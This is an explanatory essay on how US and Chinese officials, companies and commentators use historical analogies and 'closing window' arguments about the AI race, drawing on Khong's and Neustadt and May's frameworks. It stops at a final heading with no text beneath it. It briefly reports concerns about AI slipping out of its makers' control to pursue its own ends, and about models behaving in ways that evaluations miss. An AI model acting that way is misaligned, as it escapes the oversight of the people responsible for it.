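# Historical analogies and the closing-window argument in the US–China AI race

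## What is being compared, and what does a historical analogy do in a policy argument?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, to secure the chips it runs on, and to use it in their economies and armed forces. A handful of companies do most of the development, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, in China. Neither government runs the leading laboratories, though both fund research, buy AI for their militaries and set the terms of trade. Officials, executives and analysts in both countries often explain this competition by comparing it to the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, or the race to the Moon. Many of them add that little time remains to win.

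### The contest and its vocabulary

Talk of who is ahead usually concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The lead, or gap, is the time, usually in months, by which one country's best models precede comparable models from the other. In late December 2025 the technology analyst Dan Wang judged that China was behind "but not by years", in a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

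Much of the struggle over that gap concerns compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies need to train and run their models. The US government tries to keep compute scarce in China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing access to another country. A company short of compute can still gain ground through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities.

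Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, spreads across most of the economy and improves over decades. On that view, a few months' lead in developing models may matter less than how widely firms and armies adopt them. Wang leans towards this view. He wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and get workers to use the models, and he prefers the phrase "win the AI future" to "win the AI race". Roggeveen objects to the word "race" because it presupposes a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a lasting edge for the winner.

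Some people have a serious reason to think the race has a finish line, which is that AI might become able to improve itself. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a different definition, which covers only most cognitive tasks but sets the bar at the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all such tasks. AGI would lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors, and those successors do the next round faster. If that loop ran quickly enough, a country a few months ahead at the start might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.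 Wang traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and doubts the idea. He argues that unless the advantage is decisive at once, Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow closely, and America will lose its monopoly on superintelligence as it lost its monopoly on the bomb.

Belief in such a prize can do harm even if the prize does not exist. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility could set off an intense security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Those who fear this outcome, or fear that companies will lose control of their own systems, sometimes propose pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safeguards can keep up.

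### Khong's six tasks

A historical analogy is an argument that because a present case resembles a past one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. People use analogies to infer what they cannot yet observe, such as how the US–China AI race will end. They don't need them to establish what is already known, such as that AI is expensive or that China wants it.

The standard account of how leaders use historical analogies is the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992). It used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to argue that analogies helped shape the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam, against sceptics who had long suspected that leaders choose a policy on other grounds and then use history to justify it. In Khong's framework, an analogy helps a decision-maker with six tasks: defining the situation, judging the stakes,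 finding a remedy, estimating its chance of success, judging whether it is morally right, and identifying its dangers.

At the Munich conference of 1938, Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Hitler's claim to part of Czechoslovakia. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, quotes a note that President Lyndon Johnson scribbled while deliberating over Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." The analogy gave Johnson a diagnosis (an aggressor testing resolve), a measure of the stakes (country after country falling), a remedy (stand firm) and a moral verdict on the alternative. It also included an unexamined prediction that standing firm would succeed. Khong points out that the lesson of Munich rests on a counterfactual nobody can prove, that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler and averted the war.

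Other officials drew on different precedents and reached different conclusions. The Korean War suggested that American troops could save a non-communist south, but also that China might intervene, as it had when American forces neared its border. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, Vietnam, in 1954 suggested that American intervention would fail. The choice of precedent can therefore determine the forecast before anyone has looked closely at the current case.

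Khong draws on cognitive psychology to explain why policymakers so often choose poor analogies, and he argues in a later essay that the main problem is that attention to similarities hides differences. The United States Institute of Peace analysis *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* gives a current example. Because Washington and Moscow never fought each other directly, people who think of today's rivalry as a second Cold War may grow too confident that Washington and Beijing can manage a crisis. Yet the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was far more alarming than its peaceful outcome suggests, and Taiwan matters to Beijing in a way that Cuba never mattered to Moscow.

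### A worked example: "AI needs a Manhattan Project"

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Taken literally, the shorter slogan, "AI needs a Manhattan Project", implies a lot under each of Khong's headings.

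1. **The situation.** There is one thing to build, scientists have good reason to think it possible, and an enemy is trying to build it too. China stands where Nazi Germany stood in 1942. The work belongs to war, and commerce is incidental.
2. **The stakes.** Whoever gets there first can settle the conflict, and coming second means defeat. This is the decisive strategic advantage again, taken for granted.
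3. **The remedy.** The state should gather money, scientists and materials under a single authority, work in secret, and put speed ahead of cost. Applied to AI, this would mean that Washington directs or absorbs work that private companies now do.
4. **The chance of success.** It is high, since the original took about three years from its founding to a working bomb. Anyone who reasons this way is betting that AGI, like the bomb, will yield to enough money and organisation.
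5. **The moral standing.** Building the thing is a duty, because the alternative is that a tyranny builds it. The verdict depends on where the story stops. In 1942 the project looks like self-defence against Hitler; in August 1945 it ends in the destruction of two Japanese cities, after Germany had already surrendered.
6. **The dangers.** The ones that come to mind are delay and espionage. A weapon that slips out of its makers' control and pursues ends of its own does not, because the bomb had no ends. Rendall and colleagues regard exactly that loss of control as the new risk of an AI race, the one that earlier arms races did not have.

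Many people who use the phrase mean only "a lot of money, soon". They keep a weaker version of the remedy and don't rely on the history. But a listener may still accept the rest of the analogy, especially the enemy and the finish line, though no one has argued for it.

### Neustadt and May's test

At Harvard, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials how to use history, and their 1986 book *Thinking in Time* offers a way to slow this process down. Decision-makers first sort their beliefs about the present case into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers an analogy, the group lists its likenesses to the present case and its differences. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recounts May's advice that a group needed more discussion if it could not name at least three of each. An outline of the method from NASA's history office also includes asking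 what new evidence might change a presumption. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after a physician who had pressed such a question on fellow advisers during the American swine flu scare of 1976.

The Manhattan Project slogan easily meets May's standard. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. These works note that both technologies are potentially transformative, have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs and matter strategically. They also list at least as many differences. AI is software and hard to monitor, while a bomb needs uranium or plutonium; private companies lead AI development, while the state led nuclear development from early on; and AI is useful almost everywhere, while the bomb is only a weapon.

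Counting these does not show which of them matter. *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argues that anyone who draws an analogy is making a causal claim that the shared features determine the outcome and the others do not. That claim is much harder to defend than a remark that today feels like 1938. Two differences directly affect the argument behind the slogan about AI. The first is the role of private firms, which affects the remedy because a government cannot simply repeat 1942 when firms already employ the experts and own the data centres and models. The second is that, if AI is a general-purpose technology, there may be no single day on which anyone "has" it.

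It is known that companies in both countries build highly capable models. The exact balance between them is unclear, partly because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. The argument rests mostly on two presumptions: that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others, and that Beijing is also racing to get there. Rendall and colleagues dispute the second, judging that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alexander's question has a fairly clear answer for the belief about dominance. That belief would weaken if followers kept reproducing each major advance within months and the leader gained nothing lasting in between, and it would look much stronger if a laboratory's own AI began to widen its lead with each generation.

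Hatz objects to judging analogies by likeness alone. Researchers also use the nuclear past as a source of concepts, such as deterrence, as a source of cautionary tales, and as proof that statesmen once took radical proposals seriously. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. The objection is right but incomplete, and it suggests that how similar the cases must be depends on how the analogy is used. Arguing that a policy should be adopted because it worked before requires a close match. A warning requires less similarity, but the cause of the earlier failure must still be present in the new case.

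### Thinking with an analogy and persuading with one

A leader may use the same historical analogy to reach a decision or to win support for one already made. The Strategist cites research in which historical analogies in public messages moved opinion towards a foreign policy action by about 7 percent. A politician or chief executive could therefore have reason to mention Sputnik often, even if the comparison played no part in their decision.

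Private records are the best evidence of whether an analogy shaped a decision or only justified it. Johnson wrote the Munich note to himself, so he had no audience to persuade. Timing also helps, because an analogy that appears in the papers before the options have narrowed is more likely to have shaped the choice than one that first appears in the speech announcing it. The details of the policy are evidence too. Munich could have justified almost any show of force in Vietnam, so it cannot explain why Johnson escalated gradually and passed over harsher options. The Korea analogy can, because of its warning about China. Khong relies heavily on such matches between analogy and policy to argue that analogies do more than justify decisions.

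How people respond when somebody challenges a comparison also helps show whether they are reasoning with it or using it to persuade others. In Donato's account of the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade and dropped them, while the likeness between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against the strike. People who discard a comparison because it fits badly are clearly reasoning with it. It is harder to tell why someone keeps using a comparison after it is challenged. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich and failed to persuade him, but Johnson's private note suggests sincere belief more than salesmanship.

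These tests have limits. Officials persuade one another in private as well as in public, and someone may start by using an analogy as a slogan and come to believe it. For AI the evidence is also thin, because most of the deliberation behind public speeches, reports and company submissions is private. Readers can use these public texts to work out what an analogy implies and check it against the history, but they can seldom establish that the analogy caused the decision.

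### Resemblance and urgency

In this debate, the claim that competition in AI resembles some past contest tends to appear alongside the claim that the time to act is short. In strategy, a state has a window of opportunity when it temporarily holds an advantage that it expects to lose, and a window of vulnerability when it is unusually exposed to a rival for a limited time. Either can tempt a state into preventive action, which means acting against a rival now because it expects to be weaker later.

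The analogy and the closing-window claim can each be true without the other. Even if AI is like nuclear weapons, a sound comparison with the Cold War might be a reason for patience, because Roggeveen observes that while being first mattered enormously in the Second World War, it is less clear how much it mattered in the Cold War to come second, or even fourth. America's advantage in chips could also be about to run out even if nothing in history looks like AI. Only evidence about today's chips, models and laboratories could show that.

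A short window is not by itself a reason to race, either. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review study the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb briefly led people to take seriously plans for international control of atomic energy. Supporters of those plans were also in a hurry, though the plans failed.

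## Which historical comparisons do American officials and companies use?

Two precedents, the Manhattan Project and the space race, recur in the main American policy documents on AI. The earliest of those documents, from 2021, mentions the space race only to reject the comparison.

### A commission that turned down the Moon race

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* begins: "No comfortable historical reference captures the impact of artificial intelligence on national security." The commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". They also rejected a comparison with electricity, but they applied Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields" to AI.

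The commission's report relies on the Cold War more than its first paragraph suggests. Within a page of doubting that AI has a finish line like the Moon, the commissioners wrote that AI was expanding "the window of vulnerability the United States has already entered". American hawks had made the phrase "window of vulnerability" famous around 1980, when they argued that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy America's own on the ground. The commissioners also warned that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could take the lead in AI within a decade. They asked Congress for a "National Defense Education Act II", named after the 1958 act that Congress passed the year after Sputnik to pay for more teaching of science and languages. These comparisons don't contradict the report's opening, since the school spending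 of 1958 can be a useful model even if AI has no finish line.

The commissioners wanted non-defence funding for AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted armed forces ready for AI by 2025, a technology council under the vice president, and American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. The vice chair, Robert Work, warned that the military could lose its technical advantage within ten years (Defense One, 2021). Safra Catz, a commissioner and the chief executive of the software company Oracle, called the report a "wake-up call".

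The summary ends with several sentences that begin "We know". The commissioners said they knew, for example, that advances in AI build on themselves and give large advantages to whoever moves first. Neustadt and May would have classed this as a presumption. It is a milder form of the belief in a decisive strategic advantage, and much of the urgency depended on it.

### "A Manhattan Project-like program"

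The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) had fewer doubts about using a historical precedent. All twelve members voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and the first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. As part of this program, Congress would authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

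The commissioners argued that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies, above all those with first-mover advantages, would tip the balance of power. Yet they found that the United States led in AI models and total compute and, with its partners, in advanced chips. A country that is ahead may still want to hurry if it expects to lose its lead, but the Americans who started the original Manhattan Project feared that Germany was already ahead.

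Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios (2025). He said that everyone was heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The work would have to be done through "contract vehicles with AI companies", he said, and the commission had left the details to the executive branch. In the same answer he mentioned the space race and the Apollo programme. If Apollo and the atomic bomb project serve equally well, the comparison conveys little more than scale and national purpose, because the two projects differed in almost everything else, including secrecy and what success would do to the loser.

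Khong looked for a match between an analogy and the details of a policy, and here the match is loose. The wartime project also relied on private contractors, including the chemical company DuPont, but the government owned the plants and their output. Neither of the commission's two measures determines who would own or control an AGI built with public money.

The recommendation drew attention from AI policy researchers, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, which described the commission as well respected in Washington. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the evidence for it the same day, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that America race to build it. The report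 did document China's wish to lead the world in AI. Lovely argued that a country can want a leading AI industry without trying to build AGI, and that nothing in the report showed China was trying to build it.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". These mistakes are embarrassing but irrelevant to what Beijing intends. The commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equals people would meet the first condition but not the second, so Congress could not tell when the programme had succeeded.

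The commission has two possible defences. The first is that it puts some of what it learns from intelligence briefings in a classified annex, so the lack of public evidence about China's plans does not prove that the commissioners had none. The second is that Kuiken's argument doesn't depend on China racing. If the first country to reach AGI gains a great deal, America should want to be first whatever Beijing is doing. But if China isn't racing, America has less reason to hurry and more time to be careful. The second defence also leaves open what America would do with the time if it reached AGI a year or two before China, a question the pseudonymous writer Gwern raised in a comment reprinted by Obsolete. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible and hurry to copy it. Gwern could think of little short of sabotage or war that would make the lead permanent.

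### The space race in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration inherited comparisons to the Manhattan Project and the space race. In January 2025, as the administration took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that many Americans called a "Sputnik moment". In February, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's main AI strategy, was released in July. Its first page says that America and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race".

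The sentence before it defines winning as having the largest "AI ecosystem," and whoever has it will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This differs from landing on the Moon, which happened on a particular day and which nobody could reverse, because a country can have the largest ecosystem one year and lose that position the next.

The remedy also differs. A government agency ran Apollo with a single goal. The Action Plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025), and leaves most of the work to private companies. The government would remove regulations, speed up permits for chip factories and power stations, encourage companies to publish their models, promote exports of American AI to allies, and tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking tools.

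The White House web page for the plan keeps the phrase "race to achieve global dominance" and all three groups of measures, but leaves out the sentence about the space race. Nothing in the policy depends on that comparison. It is useful in an introduction because it reminds readers of a race the United States won.

### What the Genesis order borrows from the bomb

The fullest official use of the Manhattan Project comparison is in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 24 November 2025. It calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has an institutional basis that the USCC's lacked. As the order notes, the Department of Energy, which is to run the Genesis Mission, and its national laboratories grew out of the wartime project.

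What the department must build is a computing platform for science. It is to join the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud services, open up the federal government's scientific datasets to approved users, train AI models on them for particular fields, and connect AI agents to robotic laboratories that can run experiments. The order sets a quick timetable:

- within 60 days, a list of at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, in areas such as fusion energy, biotechnology and critical materials;
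- within 90 days, an inventory of the available computing resources;
- within 240 days, a review of robotic laboratories;
- within 270 days, an attempt to show the platform working on at least one of the challenges.

The order comes closest to wartime urgency in its deadlines and departs from it most in its funding. It names no sum, and in seven places it makes the work depend on what Congress appropriates. The only cost it assigns outright is that of publishing the order, which the Department of Energy must pay. A president cannot appropriate money by decree, so the lack of a sum is little guide to what the government will eventually spend. It does mean that the order alone could not create anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

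The Genesis Mission also differs from the Manhattan Project in purpose. The wartime project was meant to create one product, with an enemy in mind, while the Genesis Mission has a list of at least 20 problems that the secretary of energy must revise every year. AGI is not among its stated goals. The order refers to a "race for global technology dominance" without naming China, and it directs officials to seek opportunities to collaborate with scientists abroad. It keeps only the Manhattan Project's laboratories, its urgency and its partnership between government, universities and industry. These are reasonable things to borrow for a scientific computing programme, but they do not support the USCC's much larger proposal, which also invokes the Manhattan Project.

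### Official language in 2026

By late 2026, some of the strongest official warnings used a more recent precedent, the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. On 20 November, two Republican committee chairmen released a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The title of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to such models. "The United States has seen this movie before", the chairmen wrote of Huawei and ZTE in the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A House committee warned about the two companies' equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay billions to have it removed.

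The Huawei comparison fits AI more closely than comparisons with the atomic bomb or the Moon race. Both cases involve China, commercial products, and a worry about depending on something cheap and good enough. The comparison also implies a closing window, because the time to act is before Chinese models are embedded in American networks. It is weakest on the difficulty of removal. Replacing Huawei equipment meant sending crews to radio masts, whereas a company can often swap one AI model for another in software, although it may have to redo whatever it built on top. A downloaded model can run without any connection to China, but the chairmen found that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

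The remedies follow the precedent fairly well. They begin with building an American alternative and finding out which models are running where, and they also include sharing threat information and punishing illicit distillation, which the chairmen blame for much of China's apparent progress. The case for these measures doesn't depend on anyone reaching AGI first.

The USCC moved in the same direction. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the commission's 2026 recommendations, which include independent security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity America needs. The account mentions no new Manhattan Project, even though Kuiken had by then become the commission's vice chair. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) still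 uses the language of windows, but about Taiwan, in a chapter called "Taiwan: A Crucial Window for a Critical Partner".

The older comparisons are still in use. In July 2026 the commentator Leah Siskind described an AI model trained in China as today's Sputnik (Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*). But many politicians now speak of a "race" without naming a precedent. At a congressional hearing in June, members of both parties backed keeping America's lead (Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). A month later Babin (2026), a Republican congressman, argued in *Trump sees the China threat* that smart policy, rather than government control, would decide the race. This is nearly the opposite of what the Manhattan Project comparison implies.

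### How common is this language?

Quotations can make a way of talking look more common than it is, and the best count of such language is old. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published two studies of the subject. For the larger one, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then searched near those mentions for words that signalled one of four "frames", or ways of describing what AI is about. The words for the competition frame included "arms race", "rivalry", "battle" and "Sputnik".

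| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, appearing about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. But more than 95 percent of articles about AI used none of them. The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan, and then levelled off.

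These numbers measure something broader than historical analogy. "Sputnik" was one of many search terms, and stories about companies fighting over customers counted as competition along with stories about superpowers. The search also misses comparisons that use none of its keywords. The period ends two years before ChatGPT's release, so the figures cannot show how common the language is now.

*Mainframes*, an earlier and smaller CSET study, covered about 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. CSET sorted each use of the frame by whether the speaker wanted to explain the world, criticise the frame or motivate a change. Explanation was the most common purpose. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

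In the larger study, the top source of the competition frame was PR Newswire, a service that companies pay to distribute their press releases, with 380 occurrences. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, added 129, bringing the three to about 30 percent of the total. Many of these releases were probably ordinary boasts about beating business rivals, so they are poor evidence of a campaign about China. But they do show that companies wrote a good deal of the competitive language that the study counted as news.

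### Who promotes the race, and who gains?

*Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collects examples of the arms race argument from 2017 to 2023. Many come from people who were resisting regulation. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that privacy rights could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, also of Facebook, responded to calls to break up technology companies by saying that China would not break up its own. In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China, and a week later it emerged that all twelve had ties to large technology companies. In April 2023 Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, used China as an argument against pausing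 AI development.

Some of the examples include dates for the window. In 2017 Schmidt predicted that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be better than America by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. In July 2025 the White House still described America as the global leader in AI models. Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, started work in 2021 and called the years to 2030 "the critical window for shaping the future".

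The timeline is limited because AI Now chose its entries to illustrate an argument. It doesn't count the times companies fought regulation without mentioning China, or the times people with nothing to gain gave the same warning. It does show that people who stood to gain from the China argument used it often. AI Now also concludes that race rhetoric grew from a "sporadic talking point" into an institutionalised position. The timeline makes this plausible but can't measure it.

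Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) gives a fuller account of the money. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale and Palantir had both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won defence contracts, worth $249 million for Scale in 2022 and up to $10 billion for Palantir. It is easier to show that the companies benefited from this spending than that they influenced it. Wang's best-known warning to Congress, for instance, came in July 2023, a year after Scale won its contract.

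The lobbying against regulation is better documented. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the race with China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government on the AI Action Plan and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. The fund promised to oppose policies that would let China gain "global AI superiority".

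Some of the people behind the official documents have ties to AI companies. CSET noted that Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that Kratsios is a former managing director at Scale AI and that Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing to AGI, advised Palantir's chief executive. He was one of twelve who approved the USCC's recommendation to fund contracts for AI companies, so his job cannot explain the vote, but readers of the Reuters story had good reason to want to know about that job.

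Companies draw opposite policies from the same race, each suited to its own business, which is the clearest sign of self-interest. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers who need chips, wants tight controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which would like to sell chips to those developers, calls such controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same case in testimony prepared for a House hearing on 1 December 2026, saying that America "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (quoted in Alois 2026, *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today*).

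Having a stake in the debate doesn't make the companies wrong. Whether chip controls slow Chinese laboratories doesn't depend on what Nvidia earns. People inside AI companies inevitably have a stake, but they often know more than outsiders about what their models can do, and Transformer grants that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. Almost everyone in this debate has a stake, including the critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The same foundation funded CSET.

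Americans were attributing a Manhattan Project for AI to China well before the USCC proposed one for the United States. In 2017, according to *New Yorker* reporting that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Two years after Altman's warning, Frederick Kempe, who runs the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that executives were hearing that Xi Jinping had declared "a sort of space race or Manhattan Project around AI". Because Altman stood to gain from his claim, it is reasonable to look for independent evidence. China's own plans, budgets and speeches are a better source, since a project that size would be hard to hide completely.

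## How do Chinese documents and commentators use history and talk about time?

China's two main policies on AI mention neither the Manhattan Project nor the race to the Moon. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). In August 2025 it issued the "AI+" Initiative, which set out how AI should spread through industry, public services and daily life (State Council, 2025). The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, also covers AI. These documents and China's leader, Xi Jinping, use their own vocabulary to invoke history and urgency, and much of it is about catching up.

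### Four phrases and where they occur

In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then leader of the Communist Party, told a party congress that the first twenty years of the century were a "period of strategic opportunity" (战略机遇期). He meant a long period of relative calm abroad in which China could concentrate on growing richer. It was an unusual window of opportunity, because China had no lead that it expected to lose and only the calm could end. When the twenty years ran out, the leadership reworded the phrase instead of announcing that the window had shut. Xi told the 2022 party congress that opportunities now coexisted with risks and challenges. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 repeats this formula, with strategic opportunities that "exist alongside risks and challenges" in EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

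In its 2017 plan, the State Council applied similar words to AI, in a way closer to American usage. The first paragraph is about seizing "the major strategic opportunity" and building "China's first-mover advantage". China was to keep pace with the world's advanced levels by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The State Council was trying to gain the kind of lead that the American commissioners of 2021 feared losing.

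"Two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星) is the usual name for the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, the missiles to carry them and, in 1970, a satellite. It is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. China carried on after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, and became the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon and the fifth to launch its own satellite. Unlike the American projects, the programme suggests that a poor country cut off from foreign technology can still catch up after others have got there first. Xi drew that lesson in Wuhan in April 2018, days after Washington had barred American companies from supplying ZTE. He credited the bombs and the satellite to belt-tightening and to the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources, and told his listeners to drop their illusions and rely on themselves.

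The "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) is the current name for that ability. "New" distinguishes it from the planned economy, since companies and markets now have a part. The 2017 plan did not contain the phrase, but it called for using the socialist system's power to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". Its next principle was that the market should dominate and companies should choose their own technical routes. Xi applied the newer phrase to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where he also told officials to emphasise applications.

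The planners for 2026–2030 intend to improve this system with methods that have little in common with those of wartime Los Alamos. They would open hard problems to competing teams, experiment with prizes and with subsidies paid after the results are in, and give lead companies more say over how to do the work and divide the money. They also promise what MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) translates as "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other fields. In the chapter on core technologies, however, that promise covers chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next passage, among the scientific frontiers. The chapter's most urgent language is about bottlenecks, which makes sense in the first five-year plan since the United States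 and its partners restricted sales of advanced chips, a point made in DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan. Better Chinese chips would still help AI developers a great deal.

"Changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车) means moving to a new technology in which the leader's experience counts for less. The usual example is the Chinese car industry, which turned to electric cars after decades of trailing in petrol engines. Xi used an older version of the phrase, "overtaking on the bend", in April 2016, when he called for breakthroughs in core internet technologies. The strategy has a limited window because it works best while the technology is new and nobody has an established lead.

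| Phrase | AI plan, 2017 | AI+ Initiative, 2025 | Five-year plan, 2026–2030 | Xi Jinping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of strategic opportunity | "Major strategic opportunity" | Absent | Opportunities alongside "risks and challenges" | Party congress, 2022 |
| Two bombs, one satellite | Absent | Absent | Absent from the part on technology | Wuhan, 2018 |
| New whole-nation system | Only "concentrate forces to do major undertakings" | Absent | Present | Politburo session, 2025 |
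| Changing lanes to overtake | Only "leapfrog development" | Only "new tracks" for industry | Absent from the part on technology | "Overtaking on the bend", 2016 |

Of the four phrases, the two most historical or dramatic appear more in speeches, which have to rouse people, than in plans, which assign work. The AI+ Initiative, the most recent policy devoted to AI, uses none of the four. Its urgency lies in its adoption targets. Smart devices and AI agents are to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, and China is to have become a "smart society" by 2035. The State Council did not define penetration, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether they have met the targets.

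Chinese commentators read the initiative as a long programme. The technology outlet Synced (2025) described "a new ten-year period" at the end of which China would be "fully AI-ized". In *The AI Mandate*, Xiong compared the initiative with State Council Document No. 18 of 2000, which gave tax breaks and other help to China's software and chip industries. This is also a historical analogy, but it implies years of subsidies, local experiments and uneven results, which would be much less dramatic than an atomic bomb.

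### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

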